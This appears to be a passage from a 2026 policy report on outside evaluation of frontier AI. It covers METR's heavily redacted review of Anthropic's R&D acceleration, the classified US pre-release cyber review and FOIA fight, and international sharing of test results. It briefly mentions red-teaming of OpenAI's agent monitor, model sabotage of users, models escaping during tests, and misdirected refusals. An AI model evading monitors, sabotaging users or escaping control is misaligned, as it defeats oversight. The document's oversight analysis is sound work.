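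On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR had less access for this assessment than the phrase suggests. Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and the announcement came only two weeks before the work ended.

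Using Anthropic's equipment has a benefit for both Anthropic and METR. Anthropic's secrets stay on its own machines, so a break-in at METR is less likely to expose them. But a company can normally see what happens on its own laptops, which would be a problem for an evaluator that wants to keep a test secret from it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's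 earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and it is the one for which readers most need the underlying evidence.

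### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states at the start of the report that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

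It's hard for an outsider to judge that reason, because a company that sincerely fears a race between developers would remove the same paragraphs about its methods as a company that only wants to stay ahead. The reason also differs from the one for hiding page 14 of the Heron report, since a working attack is dangerous in almost anybody's hands, while an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving is useful to perhaps a few dozen organisations.

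METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used both rights and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

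Such a statement is more useful than it looks, because readers can compare reports if an evaluator makes the same kind of statement about redactions in each one. In the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Compared with that assurance, the November statement is a clear warning, so a developer that removes evidence can't make the report look complete.

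Even with the warning, readers can't check the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it. A second reader is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that "most" METR staff on the project held the central judgment, so even people who had seen everything didn't all agree.

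Readers also learned that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the company wasn't hiding a bad result that METR had found. But a developer that can remove questions from a review has less need to redact the answers, and a standard redaction clause wouldn't require anyone to disclose that a question was removed.

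METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued public and private versions of the risk report in August, and METR read both.

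The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

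The public sentence was true if 1.97 was the right number. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's later estimate from benchmarks has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public version presented a roughly even chance that the pace had reached 2 as a "not yet", and no reader could have noticed without seeing the private version.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

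### Redactions in earlier reviews

The redactions of November 2026 were much heavier than those METR had dealt with before. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the material removed included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions and that such a review was reasonable for a publication "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

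In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against its users or its maker. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions. METR judged the redactions justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR did a similar review for a newer model in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions, four of which Anthropic made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

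In this case, the evaluator read the redacted text and gave an opinion on whether the company had a good reason to remove it, which is more useful than only noting that text was missing. This gives the public at least one outside opinion on the redactions without revealing what the company removed.

Outside review of redactions covers only text that somebody wrote and then removed, so a company that wants few redactions can write a vaguer report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions on which the company wanted METR's opinion, but it relied heavily on evidence that it only summarised, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR tried to mark where in its review non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions, but it did not review whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate.

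In that case the review was still critical. METR (2026) wrote in May that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It objected that the staff survey was too small, too coarse and too badly framed to reveal much about the level of risk.

Evaluators can also delay a finding until it is safe to publish. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. According to Bot Mutiny, the two groups described the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified the patches, so readers have only the company's word that those flaws are gone.

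### DualChem

Scale developed the DualChem test under its CRADA with the centre and announced it in October 2026. Its work on the test shows what an evaluator can publish when its partner is a government.

According to FedScoop, the public parts describe the test and its overall results. Experts wrote the 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, information handling and other subjects. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for models in general.

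Scale also published a finding about refusals. Its researchers did not find the pattern expected of a sensible model, with refusals most common for risky questions that have little legitimate use and least common for low-risk questions that have a lot.

The questions stay secret. One researcher gave an example of the type, how to synthesise a protein, which is too general to be harmful. Scale's Max Fenkell also wouldn't share details of any other work with the centre.

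This is about the right limit on disclosure for a chemistry test, but it makes the finding on refusals hard to act on. A developer knows that models in general refuse the wrong questions. To fix its own model, it would want to see the questions the model got wrong, but showing them would spoil the test. Scale could write a second, smaller set of similar questions for developers to practise on. That would cost money, and somebody would still have to check that the practice set didn't itself teach people how to poison others.

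The government withholds some of its conclusions as well as the test questions. Fenkell said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Since the centre publishes little about individual American models, the public may learn how models do on average but not what the government concluded about any one of them.

### Standards for access, independence and reporting

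Each of these arrangements was negotiated separately. METR could tell readers about the redactions because it had asked for that right, and a smaller, less well-known evaluator might not get it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, is working on common minimum terms for access, independence and reporting. Common terms would let an evaluator decline a bad contract without seeming difficult.

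Independence is the hardest of the three to define. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR would easily meet the first requirement. It is less clear whether any evaluator meets the second if its main work requires access that only a handful of companies can give.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) compares METR to the stricter standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' rules would require METR to recuse itself. That may be right, but those rules work in a profession with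 many qualified people to choose from. Few people can judge whether an AI company's research is accelerating, and many of them know each other.

Access and independence alone don't make a test good. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made this point about the METR arrangement and said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, deals with that problem. Under it, a developer reporting on a model should explain how each test relates to a real threat, how the testers scored the answers, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how the results compare with people's, and what the developer concluded from them. Most of this can be public even if the questions can't. For example, the 50% average on DualChem would be alarming if a novice with a search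 engine scored 10%, but much less so if the novice scored 45%, and the developer could publish the novice's score without helping criminals.

Even a report that fully met the STREAM standard wouldn't let outsiders repeat every test, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, private software around it, or private questions. Outsiders could use the report to criticise a test without rerunning it, but only somebody with access can check whether the numbers are true.

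It is easier to assess what AI companies promise than how they handle testing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for this work. This is useful because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks, but the scores reflect only the written documents. A company could score well and still give evaluators only three days of basic access to its model.

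### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's summary. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

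The order of those dates is odd, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before the standard the auditor is meant to check them against exists. Until then, an auditor can only check whether a company follows its own rules. The word "or" also matters, because auditing and evaluating are different jobs. An auditor might establish that Heron's developer ran every test its policy requires without asking whether the tests were any good. An evaluator, who tests the model itself, might find that Heron can take over a network and never look at the policy.

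The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose which auditors to hire. A pledge to hire an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor may see, whether the company can redact the findings, or whether a government gets the unredacted version.

Anthropic says it is using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public evidence and "reasoned conclusions". METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes.

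A company that signs up only to satisfy the White House would be tempted to give an auditor a few documents and a strict nondisclosure agreement, then announce that it had an auditor. The January standards could prevent this if they cover what auditors get to see, but rules on internal controls alone would not necessarily do so.

### Whether redaction rights destroy independence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, too many friends at the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges wrote this in September. The November assessment further supported the argument, because the company removed most of the best evidence and cancelled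 one of the checks. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Developers and evaluators can reply that without redaction rights, evaluators would get no access. No American law requires Anthropic to let METR interview its staff, and the company would be unwise to show outsiders its estimates of algorithmic progress if they were free to publish them. Without that access, the public would have had only the August report and its statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

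METR's record is decent evidence that an evaluator can judge independently under these terms. Within six months, it published that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion, that another had understated the acceleration, and that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator afraid of the company would have softened these criticisms. Outsiders can't tell how many other criticisms METR considered and left out, which weakens the evidence, but METR reports that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

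The reply shows that some right to redact is a condition of access, but not that the right has to cover "any non-public information" or that the developer has to be the only judge. A contract could list the permitted grounds in advance, such as details that would help an attacker or a named type of trade secret. It could send disputed passages to a neutral lawyer, with a deadline of a week. It could let a second evaluator, under the same duty of secrecy, read the full text and publish a paragraph on whether the conclusion follows. Redactions could also expire, since a figure that would help a rival in November 2026 will be out of date by 2029. A company that accepted six METR employees in its offices would probably accept at least one of these terms.

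Outside evaluators need the developer's consent for access only where the law leaves that decision to the developer, as it does in the United States and Britain. Experts appointed by the European Commission don't need consent.

Redaction prevents readers from checking METR's work, which is a serious loss but a separate issue from METR's independence. The bigger threat to independence is Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, which it would still have if it stopped redacting reports. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. Fixed contracts of two or three years that the developer can't cancel because of a finding would protect independence more than any change to the redaction clause.

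## The classified US review before release and the dispute over its secrecy

Since the summer of 2026, the US government has been reviewing some American models before their release, under an order that calls for a classified test of hacking ability. Few people outside the government and the participating companies know how the review works. Classified testing of AI models began earlier, on the subject of nuclear weapons, where secrecy law is even stricter.

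### Nuclear tests and Restricted Data

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help somebody build one. Anthropic couldn't have done this alone, because a tester has to know whether an answer is correct to judge how dangerous it is, and the people who know aren't allowed to tell anyone without a clearance.

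The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts most of this knowledge in a category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In principle, a correct weapon design that Claude worked out on a company's server would be Restricted Data before any official had seen it. (Courts have never settled how far this reaches. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.)

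A developer's uncleared engineers can't see the test questions or any transcript that contains Restricted Data. They also can't ask an NNSA scientist which of the model's answers were right, because confirming a correct guess reveals as much as stating the fact. Without knowing which answers were dangerous, the engineers will struggle to block them.

NNSA and Anthropic got around this by sharing information about the questions people ask and leaving out the answers. NNSA listed signs that distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about, say, power stations or cancer treatments, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and tested it on invented conversations to avoid handing over its customers' real ones. In August 2025 Anthropic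 reported that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in early tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic got a working safeguard without seeing the classified information behind it, but its engineers would still need help from people with security clearances to understand some of the classifier's mistakes.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up the review (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models.

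A model counts as a covered frontier model if it scores above a certain threshold on the classified measure. The order contains no other test, so as written it wouldn't cover a model that could help make a nerve agent but was bad at hacking.

The Director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. It is unclear whether "determination" means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model exceeds it, or both. NIST has a consulting role in designing the system, but the NSA isn't required to consult it about the determination. The order never mentions CAISI, which was already testing models for the same ability.

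The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That would let the NSA turn classified results into something engineers without security clearances can use, as NNSA has, but nothing requires it to.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before the wider release, but the partners get the model before everyone else, for a period the order doesn't specify. If Heron were a covered model and its developer handed it over today, six weeks before release, a full review would leave 12 days for the partners. The order doesn't allow an extension if the reviewers need longer, and it gives the government no power to delay the release if they find something alarming.

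**Confidentiality and use.** Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which the order leaves to the framework. The requirement on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it could have an unreleased model capable of hacking for a month. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nobody has published the terms that determine whether the NSA may use a model for its own work while reviewing it. The order itself gives developers no right to sue if the government misuses their models, though officials who reveal developers'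 secrets could still violate the Trade Secrets Act.

Developers and the government choose **trusted partners** together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access could also let the maker of the file-transfer program in the Heron example use Heron to find and repair the program's flaw before any customer could exploit it. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners, no way to apply, and no rule for disagreements between the developer and the government.

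Under its last clause, Section 3 can't be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security pointed out that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute.

That clause limits only its own section. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The office lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI, without issuing a public order, to limit its next models to partners the government had vetted, and OpenAI agreed.

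A developer considering whether to decline a voluntary review would remember what happened in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That overstates the order's text but plausibly describes the pressure on a company. The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that major developers might decline, that the criteria might cover too few models, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

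### What unnamed sources reported about the framework

The government finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Most of what is known about its contents comes from people briefed on White House meetings who spoke anonymously to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

| | The order's text | Anonymous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
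| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions on them after release |
| When to submit | While a model is under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Security | "Appropriate" requirements | Storage in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Who is involved | The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review |

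The exclusion of open models is the biggest departure from the order's text. A developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded, so an early review would be more useful for open models. The government may have decided it couldn't do much about the many open models from China, which CAISI tests after release anyway. But the exclusion would also apply if an American company planned to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

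Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Protect Democracy's lawyers took this to mean the developer's employees. If they are right, engineers might have to wait up to a month to work on fixing a dangerous weakness. If the rule instead applies to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

A classified test also restricts where the model can run. Officials can't send classified questions over an ordinary connection to a developer's servers. Either the model has to run on a classified network, or the developer has to build a facility that meets the government's rules. High-security storage would work with either arrangement. Logs would help trace a leak, but if they recorded the testers' questions, they would be classified too, and most of the developer's staff couldn't read them.

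Asking for models close to release has a similar trade-off. Reviewers see nearly the same product customers will get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

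### The halt to CAISI's reports

The dispute over secrecy began a week after the order. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites this article as its source. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Journal's unnamed sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials responsible, and linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

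CAISI was to continue testing and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about who controls the testing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 30 June, Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's role and accepted that some findings need protection. He argued that published evaluations help American researchers build better tests, and that businesses had learned from CAISI about security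 flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The pause was either partial or temporary. NIST lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The centre has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task.

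NIST's list includes no reports on individual American models from earlier in 2026 either, so unless CAISI was preparing some, the public lost less from the pause than the headlines suggested. The pause did make CAISI less likely to start publishing such reports.

### The decision not to publish the framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August Semafor reported that these companies and Meta were still waiting for details, so they had apparently not seen the final version.

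The White House went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The framework was not classified at that point, but The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were. An unnamed official quoted by Axios and cited by Protect Democracy said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The law doesn't require agencies to publish every unclassified document, but that isn't a reason to withhold this one.

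Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* on 5 August that members of Congress were already calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control office. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group first asked for the framework's complete text. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, and it asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

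The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it needed more than the usual 20 days because it had too few people to search for the records. By the end of August, none of the four had released anything. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order an answer by the end of September.

The science office then released 132 pages, nearly all greyed out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the pages except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

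In a joint report filed with the government in court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

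The government did supply an index describing each record and the FOIA exemptions it was claiming:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another law), 5 (internal) | Doubtful for the whole text |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, with legal discussion | 7 | 5 | Strong |
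| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (commercial) | Fairly strong for customers' names |

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what officials told reporters in August. If it was classified then, officials shouldn't have discussed its contents with company staff who lacked clearances. If they classified it later, a very senior official had to take part, and they would have to explain how information companies had already received could still be secret. The government also wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the wording for any of the three classification levels. This may just be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level applies.

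The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on CISA 2015, which protects shared information about cyber threats and defences. A procedure for submitting models is not that kind of information, although a passage in it might be. Exemption 5 fits drafts and legal advice much better than a finished document that the government has discussed with outside companies. However, its protection for communications with the president can cover final documents, so that may be the government's best argument here.

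The government says it can't separate out a single releasable passage of the framework. That is hard to believe, because the public order already describes the framework's main provisions.

The government has a stronger case for keeping the draft order secret, because it reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. But the draft is also the only record the government identified on its legal authority, and it predates both the signed order and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, so either the search missed them or the companies joined without any.

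According to the index, the 28 messages run from 25 June to 17 September, although their 132 pages are greyed out. The government was therefore approving trusted partners five weeks before it finished the framework for choosing them.

The lawsuit appears to be undecided as of early December. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no later ruling is known.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

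Officials have said little about their reasons for secrecy, but there are good reasons to protect parts of the review. The usual reasons for hiding test questions apply to the benchmark. Unlike the tasks used by Heron's contractor, the NSA's may also draw on techniques it uses against foreign networks, and another country's spies could learn from them what the agency can do. Publishing detailed results would show thieves which unreleased model to steal. The names of trusted partners come from companies' customer lists, according to the government, and publishing them would also show criminals who has early access to a powerful hacking tool.

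The nuclear precedent supports less secrecy for hacking tests than it might seem to, because many people outside government know how to hack. Governments control most of the detailed knowledge of nuclear weapon design, so hardly anyone without a clearance could write a good nuclear test. UK AISI has published hacking results for named American models and described the weaknesses of its tests, while withholding details that would spoil the tests. Publishing the US agency's results would be no more dangerous, unless the classified test reveals something that the British one can't.

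Fair treatment is one of the main arguments for disclosure. Semafor noted that companies the White House hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Tom Chavez, an investor who supported Protect Democracy in court, argued that a secret regime "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants", because start-ups have no lobbyists in the room. Griff Bohm, another investor, said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule, but not on one they have no way of knowing.

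Both investors have money at stake, and they predicted harm without measuring any. Axios' sources also thought many companies with less advanced models would fall outside the framework. Those companies may still be affected as customers, because a start-up that builds its product on another company's covered model could have to wait for it while a competitor on the partner list already has access.

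Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Jake Taylor, whom Protect Democracy describes as CAISI's founding director, has called for public, standardised testing tools and argued that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. His argument goes too far for the test tasks themselves but is more convincing for the review procedure. If the procedure were public, outsiders could check whether the framework tells reviewers whom to warn if a model escapes during a test.

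Members of Congress can oversee a classified programme because they can read classified documents, but state legislators usually can't read them. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose colleagues were considering standards for AI cybersecurity, told the court that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Protect Democracy's most urgent argument, that Congress needed the records before deciding whether to renew CISA 2015, applies mainly to GOLD EAGLE and only weakly to the framework.

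Officials could also show favouritism when they choose trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Nobody has shown that this happened in the choice of trusted partners. But without published criteria, a hospital or software company that doesn't get early access can't tell whether officials had a security concern, disliked the developer or never considered including it.

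### What the government could publish without exposing the benchmark

Uncleared company staff weren't allowed to see the classified benchmark, so anything officials properly showed them can't contain it. The government could therefore start by publishing what it discussed at the August meeting, after removing companies' own information. That would probably include how to submit a model, who decides, how long each step takes and what happens if the two sides disagree.

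It could also publish a blank copy of the confidentiality terms, so that developers would learn whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations and when the agency must delete its copy. The description of security measures could be as general as "isolated storage with access logs", without giving the system's location or design.

The threshold is harder to disclose. The government could describe it in words, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level for hacking, and keep the tasks secret. It could also name the models that qualify, but this would reveal roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose five models score 35, 48, 56, 61 and 74 on a public hacking test, and the government announces that only the last two are covered. Outsiders could guess that the threshold corresponds to a public score between 56 and 61. The guess would be rough, because the public and classified tests measure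 different things, and it wouldn't help anyone answer a classified question.

A developer might use that information to keep its next model just under the threshold. But if the review is really voluntary, a developer can avoid it by declining. The objection is serious only if developers don't feel free to refuse, and in that case they have a stronger claim to know the rules.

The government could publish the criteria for selecting trusted partners, the number of partners in each industry, and the names of those that agree to be identified. It could release the other names after the model is generally available, when early access no longer makes those partners a target, unless the developer still has a good reason to keep its customer list private.

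The government could immediately state which laws it relies on for its authority while keeping its lawyers' advice confidential. An attacker would learn nothing about the test from a list of statutes.

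## Sharing between governments

The American agency in the Heron example wants UK AISI's opinion on the attack described on pages 12 to 17. Before sending those pages, it may have to settle five issues.

| What the agency needs | Who decides | In the Heron case |
|---|---|---|
| The originating agency's consent | Whichever agency produced the information | If the NSA lent a testing technique, the NSA has to agree too |
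| The developer's consent | The developer | NIST's standard CRADA requires it for proprietary information |
| A security agreement | The two governments | Necessary only for classified pages |
| A release marking | The agency that classified or designated the pages | REL TO USA, GBR allows the transfer and NOFORN forbids it |
| Protection from disclosure on arrival | The receiving country's legislature | British officials need a legal ground to refuse a request for the pages |

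The United States and Britain have had a general security agreement since 1961, in which each promises to protect the other's classified information about as well as its own. Nothing equivalent covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), so an agency sharing CUI should state how to handle it in a covering letter.

A developer can avoid some of these steps by dealing with both institutes itself. If Heron's developer has its own agreement with UK AISI, it can send its description of the misuse filter there directly, without the American agency's approval. It can't do that with the contractor's network map or the agency's own findings.

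British law protects information that the US shares in confidence fairly well, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another state supplied in confidence. British findings held by the US government are less secure. US officials can classify them, and the classification order presumes that leaking information a foreign government shared in confidence damages national security. If officials leave a finding unclassified, its protection depends largely on which department holds it. A 2000 statute (10 U.S.C. 130c) lets the Defense and Energy Departments withhold sensitive information that foreign governments provided, but it doesn't mention the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. UK AISI might therefore protect an unclassified but dangerous result better by sending it to an Energy Department laboratory than to CAISI.

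### The originator's consent

When governments exchange secrets, they nearly always require the recipient to get the supplier's consent before passing the information on. Officials call this originator control, or the third-party rule, and it applies even between close allies. If the US government gives UK AISI pages 12 to 17, UK AISI has to ask the US government before showing them to Canada's institute.

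The rule makes governments more willing to share, because without it the agency would have to assume that anything it told Britain might reach every country Britain trusts. The British government made this argument in court over Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about Mohamed's treatment. The judges accepted that the rule mattered, but an American court had already made findings about the same treatment. Parliament restricted such orders in 2013.

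In AI testing, the rule can keep a finding from the people best placed to use it. METR is an American organisation that works with UK AISI, but UK AISI couldn't show it a page from the US government without that government's consent. UK AISI also couldn't warn the maker of the file-transfer program without consent if all it knew about the flaw came from page 14. If a British report quotes two paragraphs of US material, those paragraphs need US consent each time the report goes to a new recipient.

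UK AISI could run Heron itself and find the flaw independently, and the finding would then belong to the UK. But once its testers have read page 14, they will have trouble showing that they didn't just look where the Americans had told them to. An institute that wants to be free to publish should run its own tests before reading its ally's results.

American intelligence agencies reduce the problem with a "tearline", a version of a report that omits sensitive details so that recipients may share it more widely. A tearline for page 14 might name the program and recommend switching off one feature until a fix is available. The agency could also list approved recipients when it sends the pages, which is much quicker than answering individual requests after something has gone wrong.

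### The joint tests of 2024

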